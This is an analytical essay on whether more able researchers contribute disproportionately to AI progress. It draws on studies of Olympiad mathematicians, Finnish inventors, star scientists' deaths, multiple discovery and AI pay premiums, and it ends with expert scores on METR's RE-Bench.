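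Men in the top 5% on this test were 3.5 percentage points more likely to become inventors than men slightly below the middle, after the researchers allowed for their parents' income, education and occupation. For men in the next 5%, the difference was 2.4 points. Men in the top 5% made up 19% of the inventors, which implies that about one in twenty men in that group became an inventor, nearly four times the average rate.

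IQ nevertheless explained less than 1% of the variation in who became an inventor. This is weaker evidence against the importance of ability than it sounds, because inventors are so rare. If every inventor had come from the top 5% by IQ, belonging to that group would have explained only 26% of the variation.

Aghion and colleagues also compared inventors with doctors and lawyers. They calculated that if every man had scored in the top tenth, the number of inventors would have nearly tripled, the number of doctors would have risen by 86%, and the number of lawyers would have stayed the same. Ability therefore seems to matter more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. The comparison does not measure how ability affects performance within these professions.

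American data show a similar pattern. Bell and colleagues (2019), cited in Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), linked tax records, school test scores and patents. Children with higher mathematics scores in third grade, at about age eight, were more likely to obtain patents as adults. Background also mattered. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as children born in Alabama. In Finland, the advantage of having a father in the top 5% of earners shrank by about 70% once Aghion and colleagues accounted for the parents' education and occupation and the son's own IQ.

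### Output among researchers

Agarwal and Gaule's study is the only one of these that measures how much researchers produce. It followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, and counted their mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which each country enters up to six high-school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.3.

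After allowing for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. These figures combine the two effects of ability and are hard to interpret as percentages. Many contestants never published, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which treats going from no papers to one as only a doubling.

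About half of the contestants won medals, and they went on to write an average of 5.3 mathematics papers each, compared with about 1.4 for the rest. Medallists were about 2.5 times as likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics (32% did, compared with about 13% of the others). If almost all the papers came from people with doctorates, medallists with doctorates wrote about 17 each, only about 1.4 times as many as the 11 or 12 written by other contestants with doctorates.

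In a 2018 version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaule looked separately at the roughly 1,000 contestants who earned doctorates in mathematics. Each extra contest point was associated with 2.4% more publications and 4.0% more citations, almost as much as among all contestants. On these figures, a mathematician who scored one standard deviation higher as a teenager has about 31% more publications and 58% more citations. These differences are much larger than the 3–5% estimated for truckers' miles, although a contest score is not a pure measure of cognitive ability.

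Early scores still leave much of the variation between researchers unexplained. Among contestants with doctorates, a perfect score predicts about 2.9 times as many citations as an average one. The best physicist in a thousand, by comparison, has about 14 times as many citations as the median physicist.

Contestants from low-income countries had 29% fewer publications and 43% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56% because they read the percentages directly off a logarithmic scale. Much of the gap arises because fewer contestants from low-income countries entered the field. They were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, the same difference as scoring 15 fewer points. Among those who did earn one, the gap in publications was about 25%, but this estimate is barely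 distinguishable from zero.

Weaker universities and less money at home are plausible reasons for the gap. Agarwal and Gaule also consider whether contestants from poor countries had trained harder and so had less underlying ability than their scores suggested. They doubt this, because rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials, and contestants from low-income countries were less likely to have competed before.

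### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, ability helps people do creative work only up to a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120. If this were true, higher ability could add almost nothing to productivity among AI researchers, since nearly all of them are presumably above the threshold.

These studies are strong evidence against such a threshold for becoming a researcher. The Finnish men between the 91st and 95th percentiles, equivalent to an IQ of about 119 to 125, were less likely to become inventors than the men who scored above them. The chance of inventing rose faster towards the top of the range, where men were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. In Park, Lubinski and Benbow's sample, where everyone was in the top 1%, the share with a patent or publication still increased with the score.

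A threshold for output among researchers is harder to rule out. Olympiad contestants are all exceptionally good at mathematics, and their later output rises with their scores without any obvious levelling-off. In the 2018 version, Agarwal and Gaule found this even among gold medallists. In the appendix to their 2020 paper, they report that a point on one of the two hardest problems predicted about 1.8 times as many extra publications and citations as a point on an easier one. Both findings count against a threshold, but the data include contestants who left mathematics, so the results partly reflect who stayed in the field. The steady rise among people with doctorates is stronger evidence against a threshold.

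Differences are much larger for the highest honours. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in the subject, as graduates of the top ten mathematics programmes. A high threshold magnifies differences in quality, as it does for papers in top journals, so the medallists weren't necessarily fifty times as good. If quality follows a normal distribution and an award goes to one in a thousand graduates of top programmes, a group whose average quality is about 1.45 standard deviations higher would win it fifty times as often. The Fields Medal also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who develop early, as teenage medallists did.

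Range restriction can make a threshold appear where none exists. Suppose that one standard deviation more ability always raises research output by 0.3 standard deviations, but ability varies only 40% as much among researchers as in the population. The correlation between ability and output among researchers is then about 0.13. A psychologist who tested 100 of them would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, and might well conclude that ability stops mattering once people are clever enough to be researchers.

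Tests that are too easy have a similar effect. Benbow (2009) points out that nearly all future engineers and physical scientists with doctorates score near the maximum on university entrance exams by the end of high school. Two people with the maximum score may differ greatly in ability, but an analyst would see only that people with identical scores had very different careers. The top 1% covers more than a third of the range of IQ, from about 137 to over 200, but few people are near the upper end. If IQ is normally distributed, half of the top 1% are within about four points of its lower edge, so detecting differences within this group takes a hard test and a large sample.

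The measure of success can also be too easy. If nearly everyone in a group earns a doctorate, counting doctorates cannot show who became the best scientists. Park (2007), an earlier study of the precocious youth, argues that outcome measures need high ceilings and that people need enough time to develop expertise.

### Prizes, universities, interest and hours

High scores might lead to success because they bring recognition. Olympiad medals allow a test of this, since organisers award them purely on points and set the cut-offs after the contest. A contestant one point above a cut-off is nearly as good as one just below it, but gets a better medal. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the better medal led to about 1% more publications, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% fewer to 17% more. The medal itself probably does little, although it could still be worth as much as five or six extra points.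 Everyone in the comparison had already reached the Olympiad, so it does not measure any benefit from being selected for a national team.

High scorers might also do better because they get into better universities. When Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same Olympiad who earned doctorates at the same university, each extra point was associated with 1.7% more publications and 2.8% more citations. These effects are about 30% smaller than among all contestants with doctorates, and the effect on publications is barely statistically significant. Better teaching or contacts at high scorers' universities may explain some of the difference. But a low scorer who gets into a top graduate school probably has other strengths, so comparing people within schools may understate the effect of ability.

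Family background explains little of the Finnish result. Aghion and colleagues compared brothers born no more than three years apart. A man scoring in the top 5% was 3.2 percentage points more likely to become an inventor than a brother scoring slightly below the middle. When the comparison wasn't limited to brothers, the difference in the same sample was 3.5 points. Brothers can still differ in their interests, however, and an interest in machines may both help a young man solve puzzles with shapes and lead him to become an engineer.

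Interest and hours of work are the hardest alternative explanations to rule out. A teenager who loves mathematics will probably practise more, score higher at the Olympiad, choose a doctorate in mathematics and work long hours on research. Contestants who scored one standard deviation higher were about 14 percentage points more likely to have competed in an earlier year, so the score partly reflects practice. Agarwal and Gaule accept this and define talent as the ability to solve problems as a teenager, whether it comes from innate ability, practice or both. They did not measure how long the mathematicians worked. If output were proportional to hours, someone who worked 52 hours a week instead of 40 would produce 30% more, which is about the same as the gain associated with scoring one standard deviation higher in the contest.

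The balance between a person's abilities matters as well as their level. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes a follow-up of 2,409 people from the precocious youth study, all in the top 1% at 13. Those with different patterns of mathematical and verbal ability went into different careers and kinds of creative work. Interests may develop along with these patterns, which would make it hard to separate what people are good at from what they want to do.

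### From mathematics and patents to AI research

Ability probably affects output more in pure mathematics than in AI research, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments or compute. Olympiad problems are also more like mathematical research than like choosing which training run to pay for. But the mathematics data would not show any benefit that comes from abler researchers choosing better experiments.

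*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) provides some evidence on other fields. The study counted winners of 126 major prizes in science, mathematics and engineering between 2010 and 2023, and compared Olympiad medallists with people who had been undergraduates at ten of the world's leading universities. Gold medallists in mathematics were about 70 times as likely as those former undergraduates to win a prize, and gold medallists in the informatics Olympiad, a programming contest, were about 17 times as likely. Gold medallists in physics, chemistry and biology had no statistically clear advantage.

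AI research is closer to programming than to mathematics, so the weaker result for informatics suggests some caution about applying the mathematics figures to it. However, 46% of the top informatics contestants earned doctorates, compared with 65% in mathematics. If many of those without doctorates went to work for technology companies, prizes for scientific research may not reflect much of what they achieved.

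Mathematics contestants also won 11 prizes in other fields, more than informatics or physics contestants won in all fields combined. Their skill seems useful well beyond mathematics, which would fit a large role for general cognitive ability. But Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the mathematics medallists may simply be the best of a larger pool, because their contest is older and easier to enter than the others. They also note that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in Olympiads, but a list of successful people can't show how many equally able contestants achieved much less.

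Inventors also resemble AI researchers in that many work for companies and they usually work with colleagues (the Finnish patents had two inventors on average). But the main Finnish result is about who obtains at least one patent. Aghion and colleagues found similar results for the number of patents and for citations to each man's most-cited patent, but they counted men who never invented anything as zero. These results therefore combine the chance of becoming an inventor with the output of inventors.

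That leaves the Olympiad mathematicians as the best guide to the slope in AI research, but a standard deviation of their contest scores is not a standard deviation of cognitive ability. Contestants probably differ much less in general ability than the workforce does, so the slope could be steeper if ability were measured on a scale covering the whole workforce, including drivers. But if contest scores mostly reflect years of practice and a love of the subject, greater general ability alone would raise research output by much less than 31%.

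## What happens to research when leading scientists are lost

Mathematicians who scored higher at the Olympiad went on to publish more, but a researcher's contribution to a field is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Ten discoveries that colleagues would have made within a year may contribute less than a single discovery made thirty years early. A good researcher can also contribute more than their own output by giving other people ideas.

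To estimate how research would have gone without particular scientists, economists have studied deaths and political dismissals, which remove scientists for reasons that have little to do with how their research was going. These studies don't include ability scores, so they can show how much leading scientists matter but not how much of that is due to their cognitive ability.

### Co-authors of scientists who died

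Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The scientists were in roughly the top 5% of their profession by funding, citations, patents and honours, and had an average of 47 co-authors on medical school faculties. The economists compared each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author was still alive.

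After a leading scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by 5–8% relative to a comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. The fall became statistically clear after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering.

The fall was steepest among co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's, which led Azoulay and colleagues to conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. The break-up of working teams explains little of the fall, because on average nine years had passed since the last joint paper. Lost connections don't seem to explain it either, because co-authors of stars who had recently sat on funding panels, or had worked with people who had, fared no worse than other co-authors.

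A loss of 5% for each of 47 people equals the output of about 2.4 co-authors. The average co-author had published 88 articles by then and the average star 140, so the loss is roughly one and a half times the star's own output. The estimate is crude, partly because it counts a paper twice if two of the co-authors wrote it together. But it suggests that a star's publication record could leave out more than half of what the star adds to the work of their circle.

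### Outsiders who enter the field

A field need not slow down when a star's co-authors publish less, because other people may take over. In 2008 Azoulay told MIT News that superstars "infuse their scientific field with fresh ideas". Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin qualified that view in a larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which covered 452 deaths, both sudden and expected, and followed fields instead of co-authors. They used software that groups papers by keywords, titles and abstracts to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which the stars had been working, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

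Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% in the affected subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to +11%. These figures exclude the star's own papers, which a 5% rise would offset only if the star had been writing no more than about one in twenty of the subfield's papers.

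The newcomers' work was also unusually influential. Among people who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists outside the subfield, who worked on its central questions but drew on research from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and the effect was larger where the star had been more eminent. The stars did not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals.

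The subfields did not shrink after losing a leader, and they may have become more original. But the newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote less in other fields. Science as a whole therefore lost the leader's papers and some of the co-authors' papers. This loss was offset only to the extent that the newcomers' work was more valuable than the work they gave up, which nobody has measured.

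The timing of the deaths limits what they can show. The median star died at 61, and the subfields that grew most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum. A field might do well after its founder dies at 61 and still owe its existence to work the founder did at 35. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' careers as a whole probably benefited society.

They also warn against applying their results to fields that depend on expensive equipment, where whoever controls the equipment decides who can enter. AI research at the largest scale is such a field. If a leading researcher left an AI company, a colleague could take over the experiments, but an outsider with a better idea couldn't use the company's chips.

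### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and a decade later Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare the value of people with that of facilities. The dismissals and the bombing each affected some departments much more than others.

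When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and remained lower in the long run. When a department lost 10% of its buildings and equipment, its output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing other scientists.

These results show that a department can't easily replace its best people. They are weaker evidence about the progress of science, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research abroad. In those cases, science may have lost only the time they took to resettle. The damage to departments may have lasted so long partly because strong scientists prefer to join departments that already have strong scientists.

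*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) similarly finds that Ukrainian research output has fallen since the war began mainly because of the loss of people rather than buildings.

Facilities matter less in these comparisons partly because they are easy to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) accept this for laboratory buildings and basic equipment in *The returns to physical capital*. AI companies can also buy more chips, but chips make up a far larger share of their research costs than glassware did for a 1930s chemist. Waldinger's four-to-one ratio between people and facilities is therefore a poor guide to the relative value of AI researchers and compute.

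### Discoveries made more than once

If several people make the same discovery independently, the field did not need all of them to make it. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, including calculus and the theory of evolution by natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton noted that scholars had been rediscovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, concludes from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

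Long lists of examples show that multiple discovery happens, but they don't measure how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate and puts it at 2–3% of scientific papers. The rate seems far lower for patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million patents granted from applications over a similar period.

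The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it secret until publication, so economists can see when two teams finished the same work without knowing about each other. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 such races, involving 5% of all projects.

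Merton thought that most single discoveries were really multiple discoveries in which the losers had given up. One of his arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, was that scientists worry a great deal about being beaten. Hill and Stein's survey weakens that argument because it found that structural biologists overestimated the risk. They estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted a paper, but the actual figure was about 3%.

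The races also show how citations can overstate contributions. The losing team's paper still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Anyone who adds up citations therefore credits both teams for a structure the field needed to learn only once, apart from the value of confirming the result.

### How long a discovery would have waited

When two teams make the same discovery within months of each other, neither was essential to it. But when only one team makes a discovery, others hear about it and stop looking, so nobody learns how long they would have taken. Simultaneous discoveries are therefore weak evidence of how much delay most scientists' absence would have caused.

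Clancy estimates the delay by assuming that the chance of someone else publishing a given idea stays the same every year. If that chance is 2–3%, the probability that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years is 54–67%. If it is 10%, the probability is 12%. The average wait is about 40 years at 2.5% and 10 years at 10%.

The higher rate probably applies to ideas that are obviously important, because more people pursue them. Clancy reports that in Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge would grow much the same without any one person, but many of the branches would not. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most vulnerable, because few people are looking for them.

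Periods of isolation provide some direct evidence. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact and developed different specialities. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. One anecdote can't establish a typical delay, but it shows that all the able mathematicians in a country can miss something for decades.

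The writer Brian Potter used an AI model to judge whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier. Most could not have come much sooner, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), which describes this as reassuring and names the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as exceptions. By this standard, the Wright brothers were only slightly late when they flew in 1903, since powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s. But a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will advance in two years or ten would consider a fifteen-year delay very long.

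In AI, a lack of hardware may delay progress more than a lack of ideas. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that many of the field's essential ideas existed long before anyone put them into practice, because progress in algorithms and data depended on compute. If so, a researcher who had one of those ideas a decade earlier would have been credited with it but would not have brought useful systems much closer.

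### Individuals and the progress of a field

If rivals would have made everyone's discoveries two years later, each researcher's contribution shrinks by the same proportion, so someone with ten times the output still contributes ten times as much. Duplication changes that ratio only if the best researchers' discoveries are easier or harder to replace than other people's.

Clancy's rates show how large this effect could be. Suppose an ordinary researcher makes a discovery worth one unit a year to the field, and a leading researcher makes one worth ten. The ordinary discovery attracts little competition, and someone else would have made it 40 years later, so it contributes 40 units. The leading researcher's discovery is on an obviously important problem, and someone else would have made it only 10 years later, so it contributes 100. A tenfold difference in output becomes a 2.5-fold difference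 in contribution. But if the leading researcher saw the importance of a problem that everyone else had overlooked, the delay would again be 40 years and the tenfold difference would remain.

Research taste could therefore matter more to a field than speed. A researcher who quickly solves popular problems mostly reaches results before others do, while one who picks neglected problems adds something that more researchers of the usual kind would not, as in the model where equal researchers keep finding the same ideas. The studies of co-authors also suggest that leading scientists contribute through other people's work. Differences between individual researchers probably affect the progress of an established field less than they affect personal output, because newcomers filled the gaps that leading scientists left and obviously important problems attract competition. The evidence for this is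 weaker for new fields and for researchers in their most original years.

An AI company may depend on its leading researchers much more than the field does. If a company loses a researcher and so misses a discovery that rivals make six months later, it loses a six-month lead that could be very valuable commercially, while the field is delayed by at most six months. Moves between companies are also harder to interpret than deaths. Researchers choose when to leave, perhaps because a project is failing, and they take their knowledge to a competitor. If the old company's progress slows after a departure, the failing project could be the cause, and the new employer's gain might leave the field no worse off.

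### Replacing a driver

Personal output accounts for much more of a truck driver's contribution than of a leading scientist's. When a driver leaves, someone else can usually take the load, and the company loses only the difference in output between the two drivers plus the cost of recruitment. If an average driver replaces one who is a standard deviation better, that difference is about $204 a week on Hoffman and Burks's figures. Truckers mostly work alone, so a good driver's departure presumably has little effect on other drivers' mileage.

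Duplication can still occur in driving when customers are scarce. A taxi driver who finds a passenger sooner may have taken one whom another driver would have picked up a minute later. The faster driver earns more, but the city gains only the minute that the passenger saves. A trucker with a full schedule of loads has no such rival, so nearly every extra mile delivers extra freight.

Measuring contribution instead of personal output therefore narrows the gap between research and trucking, but probably doesn't close it. Among the Olympiad mathematicians with doctorates, a contest score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 31% more publications. If competition shrank differences between researchers as much as in the example above, where a tenfold difference became 2.5-fold, that 31% would become about 11%, compared with 3–5% more miles for truckers.

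## What pay does and does not show

Companies that compete for researchers have to decide how much more to pay a leading scientist than the next person they could hire. These premiums have become so large that many people take them as proof that the best AI researchers are many times more productive than their colleagues.

### What researchers and drivers earn

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that annual pay in AI research ranges from about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to over $30 million for the best-paid people at leading AI companies, a 600-fold range. Most researchers at those companies earn around $1 million, so moving from a university to a company accounts for a factor of about 20, and differences within companies account for a factor of about 30. Epoch AI based these rough figures on surveys, a salary-data website and news reports about the best-paid researchers.

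Pay in trucking is far more equal. Epoch AI divides earnings at the 90th percentile of an occupation by the median, and gets 1.4 for American truck drivers and 4.2 for actors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* confirms the truckers' ratio, with a median of $54,320 and a 90th percentile of $76,780. The actors' ratio is much less stable, rising from 2.6 in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* to 4.9 in the May 2025 figures on its page *Actors*. Sampling error may explain some of that rise, but actors' talents are very unlikely to have become almost twice as unequal in four years.

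Even the pay ratio for truckers probably overstates how much they differ in productivity. If lasting differences in miles have a standard deviation of 15%, as Hoffman and Burks found, a driver at the 90th percentile for miles covers about 19% more than the median driver. Pay at the 90th percentile is 41% above the median. Some of the remaining pay gap depends on the employer. Truck drivers in the film and video industry average $87,150 a year, 56% more than truck drivers in general.

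The most famous pay figures for AI researchers come from Meta's recruiting in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay (Fortune, 2025). Meta disputed this, and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, implied that only a few very senior leaders might have had offers that large (Bort and Temkin, 2025, *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that the $100 million was total compensation rather than a signing bonus.

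The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, agreed to a package worth $200 million over several years. If the package covers four years, Pang earns $50 million a year, about 125 times the $400,000 median that Fortune gives for research scientists at Meta. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* points out that some of the money in such offers only replaces shares that people forfeit when they leave their old employer.

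More recent figures from China are lower. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts pay for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. A few people received packages of around 100 million yuan ($14 million) in 2025, according to the news site Phoenix's *Paying Top Large-Model Talent 100 Million Yuan a Year Is "Not Expensive"* (2026).

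### The superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can lead to large differences in earnings. According to Epoch AI, this superstar effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger quantity of work is a poor substitute for better work.

Music meets both conditions. Millions of people can stream the same song, and a fan who misses a Taylor Swift concert can't make up for it by going to two by someone else. Epoch AI estimates that Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other extremely popular singers earned $5–25 million, though it is debatable whether she is that much better. Trucking meets neither condition, since a driver hauls one load at a time and two slow drivers can replace a fast one.

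AI research has a large market, since nearly a billion people use ChatGPT and a handful of models serve them all. Whether hiring more researchers can make up for their being less able is less certain. Epoch AI argues that it can't, because companies have too little compute to test everyone's ideas. In its example, a company can run only ten experiments at a time.

Economists disagree about how much talent stars need. According to Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Rosen believes that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by less than their earnings suggest. Adler's own theory is that equally talented people can have very different success, because audiences enjoy following the same artists as everyone else. Something similar could happen in AI if investors and recruits follow whoever is already famous.

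### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has a billion users. The second-best person available to lead its research would make improvements worth $1 per user per year, or $1 billion in total. The best person is 5% better, so their improvements are worth $1.05 per user, or $50 million more per year in total. If the company can't get the extra five cents any other way, it should be willing to pay the better researcher up to that much more. If the second-best earns $2 million a year, the best could earn $52 million, or 26 times as much for being 5% better.

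The result depends on both of Rosen's conditions. With a million users instead of a billion, the same edge would be worth only $50,000. If the company could get the extra five cents per user by hiring one more person at $2 million, it would pay no more than $2 million for the edge.

The value of being 5% better also depends on the researcher's position. If a hundred people contribute equally to the improvements and being 5% better raises only one person's share, the edge is worth $500,000. Pay also depends on the researcher's bargaining power. A company with no competitors might pay the better researcher only slightly more than the other, whereas two companies of the same size would bid the price up towards $52 million.

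By Hoffman and Burks's figures, a truck driver one standard deviation better than average contributes 27% more after costs, or about $10,600 a year. That percentage is more than five times the researcher's, but the dollar value is almost 5,000 times smaller. Comparing pay gaps would therefore put the two jobs in the wrong order.

People who hire AI researchers justify high pay by comparing it with the much larger sums involved in training and running models. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, the company's co-founder says that running its models even 1% or 5% more efficiently would be worth so much that pay of $100 million over four years is "actually pretty cheap". According to Phoenix, Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruiting at ByteDance, told a Chinese magazine that 100 million yuan a year is not expensive when training costs tens of billions. The technology writer Siegler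 quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that when a company is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, it makes sense to "do whatever it takes" to hire the top 50 or 70 researchers.

These arguments hold even if the best researchers are not several times better than the rest. They also imply that pay will rise with budgets even if researchers' ability stays the same. Saving 1% of a $1 billion compute budget is worth $10 million, and saving 1% of a $100 billion budget is worth $1 billion.

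### Other causes of pay gaps

Researchers who change companies take trade secrets with them, including the results of expensive experiments that their new employer hasn't run. In China, companies are paying for these "recipes", according to Wallstreetcn's *From Interns on 5,000 Yuan a Day to Salaries Over 100 Million*. A recipe includes the size of a model, the mix of training data and the tricks that made training work. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million, so a recipe that saves a few experiments can pay for a very large salary. A researcher of ordinary talent who happened to work on a successful model would also know its recipe.

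Many of the best-paid researchers are managers. Bosworth told Meta's staff that the people who "command a premium" were filling a small number of leadership roles. A manager who makes a team of a hundred 5% more productive adds as much as five extra people, even if the manager is no better at research than the rest of the team.

Rivalry can push pay above what a researcher adds to a company. Suppose hiring someone would bring a company $20 million, and losing them to a competitor would cost it $30 million. The company should then pay up to $50 million. The Chinese commentator Ning Mingliang argues in *The Buyer's Ledger Sets the Price of AI Talent* (2026) that companies bid this way. Ning thinks ability only qualifies a researcher for the bidding, and the premium goes to whoever can relieve the industry's current bottleneck, so it shifts when the bottleneck does. Epoch AI adds that a race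 between companies could raise pay beyond the value of the work to society, as happens when financial traders spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second faster.

Employers may also misjudge how good researchers are, and bidding tends to make overpayment more likely. Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to each of five companies, and their estimates err independently with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest estimate will average about $73 million. If the price rises until only one bidder remains, it will average about $60 million, which is $10 million too much. Experienced bidders can allow for this by bidding below their estimates, but companies in a hurry may not.

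According to a count Ning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. That could mean Meta paid a lot for people who didn't stay, but the count does not separate the highly paid stars from everyone else.

### When pay changes but people don't

The best data on pay in AI research come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official earnings records. In 2001 the top 1% in industry earned about twice as much as the top 1% in universities ($595,000 against $301,000, in 2015 dollars). By 2021 they earned five times as much ($1.94 million against $392,000). Some of the most productive academics may have moved to industry in that time, but the gap in talent is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast as the gap in pay.

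Akcigit and colleagues also followed researchers who changed jobs. Three years after moving from a university to industry, researchers earned 63% more relative to similar researchers who had moved between universities. They wrote 64% fewer papers and obtained more than six times as many patents. Their work may well have become more valuable once they had a company's compute and customers. But these were the same people, so higher cognitive ability can't explain the rise in their pay.

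Demand can also fall. Wei recalls that Chinese companies paid new PhDs with no experience 3–4 million yuan a year in 2023 and 2024, when many companies were building large models. By 2026 only a few companies were competing, and some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading AI companies could not get interviews. Wallstreetcn reports instead that the pay an ordinary researcher will accept rose from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million in a year. The accounts disagree about the market, but in both, pay changed much faster than researchers' abilities could have.

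### How large the productivity gap could be

The best researchers may still be much better than the rest, because pay alone does not show the size of their edge. In the worked example, the most a company should pay for an edge is the size of the edge multiplied by the value of the work it applies to. A $50 million premium is consistent with a 50% edge if the work is worth $100 million, a 5% edge if it is worth $1 billion, and a 0.5% edge if it is worth $10 billion. Outsiders know roughly what the premium is, but not how much of the company's value depends on one researcher.

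Pay can understate the productivity gap as well as exaggerate it. Employees rarely receive the full value they add, and Mann's comment suggests that companies think they are getting a bargain. Pay also depends on how much better a researcher is than the next-best person available, who may be much better than the median. If ten researchers were each ten times as productive as the median but only one company wanted to hire them, competition among them would hold down their pay.

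The superstar explanation partly supports the view it seems to refute. In Epoch AI's version, a researcher with a small edge earns much more because hiring additional researchers can't supply what the best one does, which implies that quantity can't fully replace quality. For AI forecasts, this would mean that a million copies of a median researcher might still miss insights that one copy of the best would have.

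But the best researcher's advantage can be small even if no number of lesser researchers could replace it. If the best researcher learns 5% more from the same experiments, putting that researcher in charge of all of them would make research about 5% faster, whatever companies are willing to pay. High pay also may not show that stars are irreplaceable. *Substitution and superstars* (Perri, 2014) shows that in Rosen's model, earnings rise faster than talent because more talented people also produce more. That could happen in an AI company if the best researchers got the largest projects, even if several lesser researchers could have done the same work.

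### Pay and cognitive ability

None of these pay figures comes with a measure of cognitive ability. Even if pay matched productivity exactly, it would show only how much output varies between workers, not how much of that variation is due to ability.

Companies seem to bid mainly for people with a record of success on large projects. A recruiter quoted by Wallstreetcn says only about 200 people in China can lead the training of a large model from scratch. Few companies have enough chips to give anyone that experience, so an equally intelligent researcher who has never worked at one of them is unlikely to be among the 200.

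## Tests of people and AI systems on AI research tasks

Fame, bargaining power and access to compute can't affect who does best in a test that gives every researcher the same problem, hardware and deadline. Several groups have run such tests on AI research tasks, but they recruited human experts mainly to compare them with AI systems, and published much less about how the experts differed from one another.

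### Differences between experts on the same task

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems such as making a training script run faster. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. It scored each attempt on a scale where 0 is the starting solution it supplied and 1 is a strong solution of its own. About 18% of the attempts scored 0, and 24% scored 1 or more.

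These scores vary widely for people chosen for their expertise, but at least 51 of the 61 made only one attempt. A low scorer might be a weaker researcher, or might have had an unfamiliar problem or a bad day. The scores also don't measure how many times more productive one expert was than another, since an attempt that scored zero after eight hours might have succeeded in the ninth.

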